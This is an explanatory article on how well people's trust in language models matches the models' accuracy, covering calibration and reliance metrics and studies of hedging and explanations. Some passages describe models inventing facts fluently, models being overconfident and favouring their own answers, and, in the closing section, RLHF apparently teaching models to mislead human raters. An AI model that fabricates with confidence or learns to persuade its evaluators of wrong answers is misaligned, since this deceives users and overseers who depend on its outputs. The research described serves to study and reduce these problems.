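# Does users' trust in language models match how accurate the models are?

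## What does it mean for trust to match accuracy, and how is it measured?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of text. Users' trust in a model matches its accuracy when they believe it is right about as often as it actually is. Users who believe a model is more accurate than it is overtrust it, and those who believe it is less accurate undertrust it. To measure the match, researchers can collect people's views of how likely the model's answers are to be right and compare them with its accuracy, which is the share of its answers to a set of questions that are correct when checked against known answers.

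Research on industrial automation was the first to study how trust matches accuracy, because operators had to decide when to rely on a machine. In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See used the word "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a system and the trust the system deserves. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) explains that in Lee and See's scheme, too much trust leads to misuse of the system, and too little leads to disuse, where people don't use a good tool.

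### How a fluent answer comes to be wrong

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They then asked GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model for the title of his dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. None of the models searched the web.

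A model trained on enough text almost always spells correctly, because spelling follows patterns. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if it appears once in the training text, or never, the rest of the text doesn't help the model work it out, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound from this: if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could in principle teach it to answer "I don't know". They argue that this happens too seldom because most standard tests give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains. The bound is a mathematical result about an idealised setting, while the explanation based on test scores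 is a plausible argument about incentives.

A language model states a wrong birthday as fluently as it would state the right one. Fluency comes from patterns in language, so it is little evidence of whether the model is right about facts that follow no pattern.

Users often can't spot a chatbot's errors because they are asking about something they don't know, and checking an answer properly can take as much effort as finding it without the chatbot. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that models present fabricated content in the same confident prose as facts, often with the citations and structured layout an expert would use. It also notes that an answer may be partly right, so users can't simply judge it right or wrong. According to earlier work cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025),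 users rarely check answers systematically, and coherent, confident text can lead them to overestimate its reliability.

### Three quantities that share the name

Studies use the word "trust" for at least three things, and findings about one do not carry over to the others.

Reader confidence is the probability a person assigns to a particular answer being correct. For example, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a model's answer and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was correct. Confidence can be compared directly with accuracy because both are proportions between 0 and 1. The comparison requires many answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that a reader who gave it 0.7 was mistaken. If her confidence matches accuracy, about 70%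 of the answers she rates 0.7 will be correct.

Survey ratings measure trust in a system as a whole. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), participants rated their agreement with statements such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system" from 1 to 7. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) used a scale from 1 to 5 and found that students who used ChatGPT often gave higher ratings than those who seldom did. Ratings are useful for comparing groups of users in this way, or for comparing interfaces. But a rating of 4.4 out of 7 does not correspond to any known percentage of correct answers, so it can show that trust is higher than in another group, but not that it is too high. Some statements do not concern correctness, such as "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind," from a questionnaire that Schemmer,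 Kühl and colleagues used in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023).

Reliance means acting on an answer, usually by adopting it as one's own. For each question, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded whether participants accepted the model's response as their final answer, opened its links, or ran their own search. Researchers can compare these choices with whether the model's answer was correct, but they can't infer from them how likely participants thought it was to be correct. Someone may adopt an answer she thinks has a 40% chance of being right because she has nothing better, or hold back from one she gives an 80% chance because a mistake would be too harmful. Logs of real conversations are even weaker evidence because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, they record what users typed next but mostly omit their beliefs and later decisions.

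*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments from 2019 on whether explaining a system raises trust in it. Lai and Tan found that it does, measuring trust as the percentage of cases in which people went along with the machine. Cheng and colleagues used a survey scale and found no effect. These results may not contradict each other, because the two studies measured trust differently.

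Where this has been measured, ratings and behaviour are moderately correlated. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. One can also change without the other. Schemmer and colleagues found that people followed correct advice more often when the system highlighted the words behind its verdict, but their average trust rating barely differed (4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting, 4.40 with it). In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited text written by a language model. They gave lower trust ratings when the interface matched each claim in the model's answers to evidence in the source papers than when it showed ordinary citations, but they kept just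 as much of the model's text.

### Calibration and discrimination

Measuring trust as readers' confidence in a model's answers allows the most exact comparison with accuracy. For example, suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. Three people read all ten answers and estimate the probability that each is correct.

| | Probabilities given | Average confidence minus accuracy | Expected calibration error | Area under the curve |
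|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.9 to every answer | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Reader B | 0.7 to every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reader C | 0.9 to six right answers and one wrong; 0.2 to one right and two wrong | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.76 |

Average confidence minus accuracy is the simplest of the three measures. Write $p_i$ for the probability that a reader gives to answer $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $N$ be the number of answers:

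$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

A positive gap means overtrust and a negative gap means undertrust. The measure's weakness is that errors in opposite directions cancel. If a model gets seven of ten answers right, a user who is certain of the three wrong answers and gives each right one a 4/7 probability of being correct has an average trust of 0.70. That equals the model's accuracy, so the gap is zero, even though the user trusts the wrong answers more than the right ones.

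Expected calibration error prevents most of this cancelling. A researcher sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence (all those near 0.9 together, all those near 0.2 together), compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers in it that are correct, and averages the absolute differences, with more weight for fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

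Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Reader C has seven answers at 0.9, of which six (0.857) are right, and three at 0.2, of which one (0.333) is right. Her error is 0.7 × 0.043 + 0.3 × 0.133, or 0.07. The reader who had everything backwards scores 0.60. Because the formula uses absolute differences, a study that reports only calibration error doesn't show whether its readers trusted too much or too little.

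The choice of bins also affects the result. Steyvers and colleagues used bins of equal width, while *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers. With only ten answers, the second method would put one answer in each bin, and Reader B's error would jump from 0 to 0.42, because no single answer can be 70% right. Because sparse data inflate the measure in this way, Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants judged forty answers each, pooled everyone's judgements before computing it. But pooling can hide individual errors. If the answers one person rates at 0.9 are always right and those another rates at 0.9 are right 80% of the time, an equal mix of the two looks perfectly calibrated.

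The area under the curve, or AUC, is a measure of discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones whatever its average level. The name comes from a graph, but the number has a plain meaning, which *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) states exactly: it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with half credit for ties. With $N_R$ right answers and $N_W$ wrong ones,

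$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_R N_W}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An area of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is what random numbers would achieve. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. Readers A and B tie on every pair. Reader C ranks the right answer higher in 12 pairs, ties in 8 and gets one the wrong way round, so her area is (12 + 4)/21. The half credit matters whenever people give the same number to many answers. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print credits strict wins only, which would give Readers A and B an area of 0, although they themselves describe 0.5 as chance level.

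Reader B is the best calibrated of the three but cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A person could do as well as B by knowing only the model's overall accuracy and repeating it for every answer, but doing as well as C requires picking up something about the individual answers. A reader can also discriminate well without being well calibrated. One who gave 0.3 to every right answer and 0.2 to every wrong one would have an area of 1 and a calibration error of 0.55.

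Both measures also apply to model confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer, which researchers read from its internal scores or ask it to state in words. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a clear case in which only one of the measures improved. GPT-4.1 got 296 of 554 choices right in a placement task, about 53%, with an average confidence of 97%. Rescaling its probabilities lowered its average confidence to 53% and the gap between confidence and accuracy from +0.438 to almost exactly zero. The area under the curve went from 0.644 to 0.623, so the rescaling did not make the wrong choices easier to identify.

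*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates what a given area under the curve means in practice. Published figures for model confidence on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an area of 0.71, a model that is wrong 25% of the time can reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, but it also has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an area of 0.85, it still has to withhold about 28% of them.

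Steyvers and colleagues compare readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Their calibration gap is the readers' calibration error minus the model's, and their discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus the readers'.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Where a study records what people did, it has no probabilities to average, and researchers count two kinds of mistake instead:

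$$\text{overreliance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers adopted}}{\text{wrong answers shown}} \qquad \text{underreliance rate} = \frac{\text{right answers rejected}}{\text{right answers shown}}$$

Suppose the three readers adopt every answer they put above 0.5. Readers A and B then adopt all ten, for an overreliance rate of 100% and an underreliance rate of 0. Reader C adopts one wrong answer of three (33%) and rejects one right answer of seven (14%). Reader B is perfectly calibrated, yet she overrelies at every opportunity. Adopting all ten answers is still her best policy if she cannot tell which are wrong and would get fewer than seven right by herself. Schemmer and colleagues argue more generally that when people cannot detect an advisor's errors, they should always follow it if it does better than they do on average, and never if it does worse. A high overreliance rate is therefore weak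 evidence of carelessness unless the reader could have caught the errors.

Plain agreement is a worse guide. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of a person's decisions that coincide with the system's, and two parties who would have said the same thing anyway score high on it. To remove this overlap, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer first, then show the advice, then allow a revision, and they count only the cases where exactly one of the two, person or advisor, had it right at the start:

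$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the correct advice}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the advice correct}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept her correct answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the advice wrong}}$$

In a task with two options, the shortfall from 100% on the first measure is underreliance, and the shortfall on the second is overreliance. In the experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an older kind of text classifier, not a language model. Without explanations, people accepted correct advice in 30% of the cases where it would have corrected their mistake, and kept their correct answer in 72% of the cases where the advice was wrong. When the advice came with highlighted words as an explanation, the first figure rose to 39%,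 a difference of borderline statistical significance, and the second was about the same, at 69%. Counting only how often people agreed with the advice would have shown a modest rise in compliance, without separating correct advice from wrong advice.

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used simple rates of over- and underreliance, ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third scheme. When a person starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong, the simple rates count this as overreliance, but Schemmer and colleagues' scheme leaves it out. Thirteen of the studies reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. Measuring overreliance alone is misleading because a person who rejects all advice would get a perfect score.

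A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at telling good advice from bad. When an advisor is mostly right, people who follow it more often will score higher. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But when the results were split by whether the advice was right, there was no sign that people had become better at telling good advice from bad. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance.

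Nearly all these rates assume that an answer is either right or wrong and that a person either accepts or rejects it. But a chatbot's paragraph may contain four true statements and a false one, and Raees and Papangelis describe measures for such output as highly underexplored. *PaperTrail* works around this by measuring how far people's final text departs from the model's, which shows how much they kept but not whether they kept the right parts.

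These numbers also depend on the set of questions. Reader A's constant 0.9 is overtrust on questions where the model gets 70% right, but would be perfect calibration on questions where it gets 90% right. Experimenters often deliberately pick items with many errors because they want to study errors. In the hotel-review experiment, the classifier was 86% accurate, but half of the advice selected for participants was wrong. A measured gap between trust and accuracy therefore depends partly on which items the experimenters chose.

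## How far does a reader's confidence in an answer differ from the model's own?

Steyvers and colleagues measured this difference in experiments published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. They collected probability estimates from 301 people in the United States and compared them with the model's own confidence in the same answers.

### How the experiments measured the model's confidence

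A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. For multiple-choice questions, which had four options, the researchers read off the probabilities the model gave to the tokens A, B, C and D. They rescaled these to add up to 1 and took the largest as the model's confidence. They did this for GPT-3.5 (released by OpenAI in 2022) and PaLM2 (released by Google in 2023) on all 14,042 questions in MMLU, a test that runs from high-school subjects to professional exams.

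Trivia questions with short free answers have no fixed options to compare, so the researchers had the model answer first, then showed it the question with its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues call this third model GPT-4o, but they ran the experiments on GPT-4o mini, a smaller, cheaper version.

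For each model, the researchers chose 350 multiple-choice questions or 336 trivia questions so that low, middling and high model confidence were about equally common. If the model had been nearly always sure and nearly always right, readers would have had little to tell apart. But this selection also lowered accuracy. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a 5,000-question trivia sample right, but only 63% of the 336 questions that people saw. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got 55% and 50% of their questions right. A reader whose confidence matched GPT-4o mini's usual accuracy on trivia would therefore count as overtrusting it here.

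Participants saw each question with the model's answer and an explanation, but not the model's probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations that the model wrote when asked simply to explain its answers.

### Readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones

| | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | AUC, model | AUC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
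| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Readers' confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers only a little better than chance, as measured by AUC, while the models' own confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78. This gap is similar for all three models and largest for GPT-4o mini, the newest. The gap is exaggerated if the AUC calculation gave no credit for ties, as the printed formula implies, because readers can give two answers the same rating while a model's probabilities almost never tie.

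The calibration gap is less uniform. UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, announced the study by saying that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models. The multiple-choice results support this well: readers' calibration error was about 0.14 to 0.16 higher than the model's, mostly because they gave high probabilities to answers that were often wrong. On the trivia questions the gap was only 0.024. GPT-4o mini was itself badly calibrated there, but it gave its answers probabilities that were too low. Readers still erred towards overtrust, though much less than with the other two models. On an error score that counts only confidence above accuracy, they scored 0.084 with GPT-4o mini, against 0.220 with GPT-3.5 and 0.229 with PaLM2.

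Knowing the subject did not seem to help. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments estimated how well they would do on each topic unaided. With GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half the questions right had an AUC of 0.600 and the others had 0.579, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These are self-ratings from people without specialist training, so they are weak evidence about real experts.

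The explanations gave readers very little information about how confident the model was. The researchers' prompt told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer, so a model that put a 40% probability on option A argued for A much as it would have at 95%. Steyvers and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the explanations sound so sure. The first is that training may reward convincing text, because developers train chat models on people's preferences between responses and people prefer long, detailed explanations. The second is that once the text contains an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

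### Longer explanations and hedging phrases

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers prompted the models to write explanations saying they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure, each at three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones had a median of 34, and the shortest were one sentence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the bare sentence. The extra text did not help them spot errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence, and the statistical test favoured no difference between the two. Both figures are low partly because the study showed every question with every phrase, to different readers, so the phrases carried no information about which answers were right.

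The phrases had a strong effect for all three models. Readers gave the lowest probabilities after "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure", and the highest after "I am sure". Some of this effect may come from the arguments in the explanations rather than the phrases. For example, one question describes a moving cart that hits a stationary one and sticks to it. The correct answer is A, that the two carts then have the same velocity. When GPT-3.5 was told to be unsure and brief, it gave a muddled reason for doubting A and concluded that the correct answer was D. A third experiment, with 81 more people, reduced this problem by having the model rewrite its original explanation in a doubtful, fairly sure or sure tone. The results were similar.

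### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If readers respond to hedges, a developer could make the hedges informative by tying them to model confidence. Write $p$ for the model's confidence in its answer and choose two thresholds, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{"I am not sure"} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{"I am somewhat sure"} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{"I am sure"} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

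Steyvers and colleagues simulated this rule by filtering ratings they had already collected, not by showing participants a model that followed it. For an answer with a confidence of 0.9, they kept the ratings from people who had read "I am sure" and discarded those from people who had read a hedged version. The remaining ratings approximate those readers would have given if the model had followed the rule.

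The gaps in AUC and calibration error both narrowed. Readers' AUC rose from 0.589 to 0.694 for GPT-3.5, from 0.602 to 0.652 for PaLM2 and from 0.593 to 0.689 for GPT-4o mini, which closed between a third and two thirds of the gap with the model's own AUC. Their calibration error fell from 0.264 to 0.150 for GPT-3.5, from 0.291 to 0.225 for PaLM2 and from 0.165 to 0.111 for GPT-4o mini. For GPT-4o mini, the readers' final error was lower than the model's own.

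These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best result on the same ratings used to calculate them. For GPT-3.5, the best thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75. Averaged over every pair of thresholds they tried, including poor ones, the AUC was 0.649 and the calibration error was 0.203, still better than with ordinary explanations. A sensible pair chosen in advance would probably give results between these averages and the best figures. Filtering also can't show how readers' responses change over time. A person who finds that "I am sure" goes with correct answers might come to rely on it more, or might stop noticing it.

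Participants' answers did not become more accurate when their confidence better matched the model's accuracy. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question after seeing the model's response. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and their accuracy was almost the same as the model's (51% against 52% for GPT-3.5, 45% against 47% for PaLM2). When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Applying the rule did not change these results. Correctly doubting an answer doesn't improve a reader's accuracy if that answer is still her best guess. A hedge should be more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert, which the experiment didn't allow.

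### Do models have usable confidence to convey?

Under the matching rule, a reader gets only as much information as the model's confidence contains. A reader who reproduced GPT-4o mini's probabilities perfectly would still rank the wrong answer higher in about 22% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Other published figures are similar or worse. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* cites an AUC of 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o mini writing biographies.

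That position paper proposes a more modest aim for hedging, which is to reflect only the model's own consistency. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a different one. A developer could achieve this without any way of detecting falsehood. But a model can be consistently wrong, in which case its wording would be faithful to its internal state and the reader would get a false answer with no warning.

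*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models, from Claude Haiku 3 (2024) to GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). Each model was asked for the probability that its answer was right. On average, the models gave a probability of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on law-school logic puzzles and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well.

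To vary difficulty without changing the kind of question, the researchers built a test from US life tables. They gave each model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked it to guess the age at death and state how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For the one-year range, the models stated a 34% chance on average when the true probability was 10%. For the 20-year range, they stated 81% when it was 92%. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people, who are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

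Five of the 11 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On the life-table test, they averaged 53.5% confidence and scored 54.2%, while the six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%. Stated confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. But in this test the question itself shows how hard it is, since a one-year window is harder to hit than a 20-year one. An obscure trivia question gives no clue about whether the model's training text contained the answer, so the result doesn't establish that reasoning models can tell when they have recalled a fact wrongly.

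Part of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families before and after that training, measuring confidence by the probabilities of the four answer letters. Accuracy on MMLU rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, while calibration error rose by 13.1 points. Putting the question in chat format added another 2.7 points to the error. For the larger Qwen3 model, calibration error went from 0.040 to 0.137.

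They also showed the trained models a question with a candidate answer and asked how likely it was to be correct, placing the answer either in the model's own earlier message or in the user's. The models gave the same answer more confidence when it appeared as their own. The difference was 16 points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 18 when the models gave a percentage, and 27 when they picked from a scale of words running from "very low" to "very high". This fits the conjecture that a model tends to support whatever answer already appears in its own text. Presenting the answer as the user's before asking for confidence is therefore an easy remedy, and it did improve calibration. The models rated every option of every question, so three quarters of the answers they judged were wrong, and the raw errors are larger than they would be for the answers a model would actually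 choose.

Chatbots also seem to learn little from their own performance within a session. Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and chatbots to predict their scores on a task, then to estimate them afterwards. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (2025), people who did worse than they predicted lowered their estimates, while the chatbots, if anything, became more overconfident.

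Matched wording can still work when a model is overconfident in this way. If the model's probabilities are all too high by a similar amount, a developer can raise the thresholds so that "I am sure" again goes with the right share of correct answers. The rule does need discrimination, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report no AUC, so their results don't show whether chat training damages that too. The effect of difficulty that Michael and colleagues found is a more serious problem. When the same stated confidence goes with different accuracy on easy and hard questions, thresholds that suit science trivia will make the model sound too sure about logic puzzles, and someone who asks about both would have to interpret "I am sure" differently for each.

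### Confident wording in other languages

A model can also choose its own hedges rather than follow a rule based on its probabilities. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested how informative such hedges are. Models seldom hedge unless asked, so the researchers used examples to prompt GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models to put a phrase such as "I think" or "It's definitely" in each answer to 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages. Native-level speakers rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and the researchers trained classifiers on those ratings to label the Llama answers.

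When GPT-4o used a phrase that sounded certain, its answer was wrong 11% of the time in English, 15% to 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. The smallest Llama model was wrong between 38% (English) and 77% (German) of the time when it used such phrases. The Llama models were about as accurate when they hedged as when they sounded certain, so a reader could learn almost nothing about their accuracy from their phrasing.

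The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions, half in English and half in the other language, with only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Japanese speakers also relied on hedged openings more often in Japanese than in English. In Japanese, people commonly use phrases like "I think" even when they are fairly sure, and GPT-4o also used weak phrases often, in 59% of its Japanese answers.

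Rathi and colleagues multiply the reliance rate by the error rate to estimate how often a person would accept a wrong answer that sounds certain. For GPT-4o, the estimate is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The reliance rate comes from geography trivia and the error rate from a different test. The estimate also covers only answers with strong phrases, which made up 42% of GPT-4o's answers in English, 53% in German and at most 41% in Japanese. Strongly worded wrong answers that a person would accept are therefore about 3% of all answers in English, 5% in German and at most 5% in Japanese. Accepted wrong answers with weaker phrases would add to each figure.

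Whether relying on 66% of answers is too much depends on the model. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time on the multiple-choice test, so a person who relied on 66% of them and looked up the rest would be, if anything, too cautious. The smallest Llama model's strongly worded Japanese answers were wrong 70% of the time, so relying on 79% of them would be a mistake. People in the experiment could not respond to this difference because they saw only the opening words.

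### Beliefs that readers bring with them

Readers may also expect an AI to be confident before they see any of its wording. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming tested this in seven experiments, each with between 52 and 113 participants after exclusions, which they report in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026). Participants watched humans and AI systems make decisions and judged how confident each one was in each decision. They sensibly took account of how difficult the decision was and whether the agent had been right, and they attributed more confidence to quick responses, as HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* (2026) also reports.

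Colombatto and Fleming found that people consistently attributed more confidence to an AI than to humans who performed equally well. This held for decisions about what an image showed and for general-knowledge questions, whether or not the researchers described the AI in human-like terms, but it did not hold for judging emotions. When they manipulated people's beliefs about how accurate the agent was, the confidence people attributed to it also changed, which is good evidence that those beliefs cause the effect.

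The participants judged how sure the agent was, not how likely it was to be right, whereas Steyvers and colleagues measured readers' own confidence in the answer. A reader can think a machine is certain but wrong. Still, the result suggests one reason why a plain, unhedged chatbot answer reads as confident. If readers expect AI to be accurate on factual matters, they will assume it is confident even when the text doesn't say so.

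### What results from older models can support

GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini are well behind the models people use in 2026, but the findings about readers should stay relevant longer than the findings about models. With every model in the study, people were more confident in longer explanations and less confident in hedged ones, and they couldn't spot errors in a fluent paragraph. Newer models write at least as fluently, so there is little reason to expect people to judge their accuracy any better by reading their explanations.

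The amount of overtrust is much less likely to carry over to newer models, because it depends on accuracy. If accuracy has risen while readers' confidence has stayed the same, some of the overtrust in the 2025 paper has disappeared, even if readers are no better at judging answers. Overtrust may also have grown, if people's expectations have risen faster than the models have improved.

Researchers can't simply repeat the measurement on the newest systems either. Michael and colleagues could not obtain token probabilities from GPT-o3 or usable ones from DeepSeek's models. Even when a developer supplies them, a model that reasons in writing has often named its answer before it reaches the final letter, so that letter's probability is high whether or not the reasoning was sound. Studies of such models have to rely on the confidence the models state when asked, or on how often they repeat an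 answer. If reasoning models' better calibration on the life-table test extends to factual questions, their confidence is more informative than GPT-3.5's was, and a default explanation that leaves it out would make the calibration gap wider than the one Steyvers and colleagues measured.

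## Do people notice wrong answers, or act on them?

Steyvers and colleagues asked readers to estimate how likely answers were to be correct, and the readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Most chatbot users decide whether an answer looks right, and then whether to use it, without ever estimating a probability. Other researchers have studied these two decisions by having people judge answers as right or wrong, and by recording whether people use answers the researchers know are false.

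### Judging answers that people can't check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the vocabulary but could rarely solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

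People who saw only the question and the answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Their verdicts were correct 53.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A second group also read the reasoning trace, the text the model produces while working towards an answer, and accepted 75.0% of the right answers and 54.0% of the wrong ones. A third group read an explanation that another model had written afterwards to argue for the answer, and accepted 74.0% of the right answers and 58.0% of the wrong ones.

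Reasoning traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 points, left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, and raised the share of correct verdicts to 60.4%. These effects are milder than the claim in the paper's abstract that traces and after-the-fact explanations both make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are correct. The results for explanations fit that claim better, with acceptance of wrong answers rising from 54.2% to 58.0%. But that rise could easily be chance, because each group had only 25 people, who together made about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The firmer result is that all three groups accepted more than half of the wrong answers, even though they were paid to catch them.

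Before each answer appeared, participants said whether they knew the solution at once, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. Those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time on problems they said they knew, 47.4% on problems they thought they might solve, and 46.7% on problems they said they couldn't. They were better at judging answers when they already knew the solution, but not when they only thought they could find it.

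### Noticing flawed reasoning

In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 participants each entered six factual queries, read a model's replies with step-by-step reasoning, and accepted or rejected the answers. Half of the replies had an error in the reasoning but not in the answer. One query was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Both versions of the reply correctly answer no, but the flawed reasoning first puts Miami in California and then on the Atlantic.

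People accepted the answer 94% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 86% of the time when it was flawed, and their trust in the information fell from 4.09 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. So some people noticed the flaws, and several told the researchers that a contradiction between the reasoning and the answer had made them wary. But if the answers were correct, as in the Miami example, the drop in acceptance is underreliance, because the flawed reasoning led people to reject correct answers. The experiment doesn't test the more dangerous case, in which a wrong answer comes with reasoning that looks sound.

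Sun and colleagues also ended some replies with a sentence expressing certainty or hesitation. Acceptance was 96% after a sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", 84% after a hesitant one and 91% with neither. A hesitant sentence lowered acceptance about as much as a factual error in the reasoning, even though it appeared equally often with sound and flawed reasoning. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only when people clicked a button made no significant difference, but with 22 or 23 people seeing each format, the experiment could have detected only a fairly large difference.

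### Does training on human approval make errors harder to spot?

Steyvers and colleagues conjectured that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's preferences, rewards convincing text. In RLHF, a second model learns to predict how people would rate responses, and the developer then trains the chatbot to give responses with high predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers, this training could make wrong answers more convincing.

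Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small open models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, comparing each before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, the model wrote a short program, which ten students had ten minutes to judge and could run on their own test cases.

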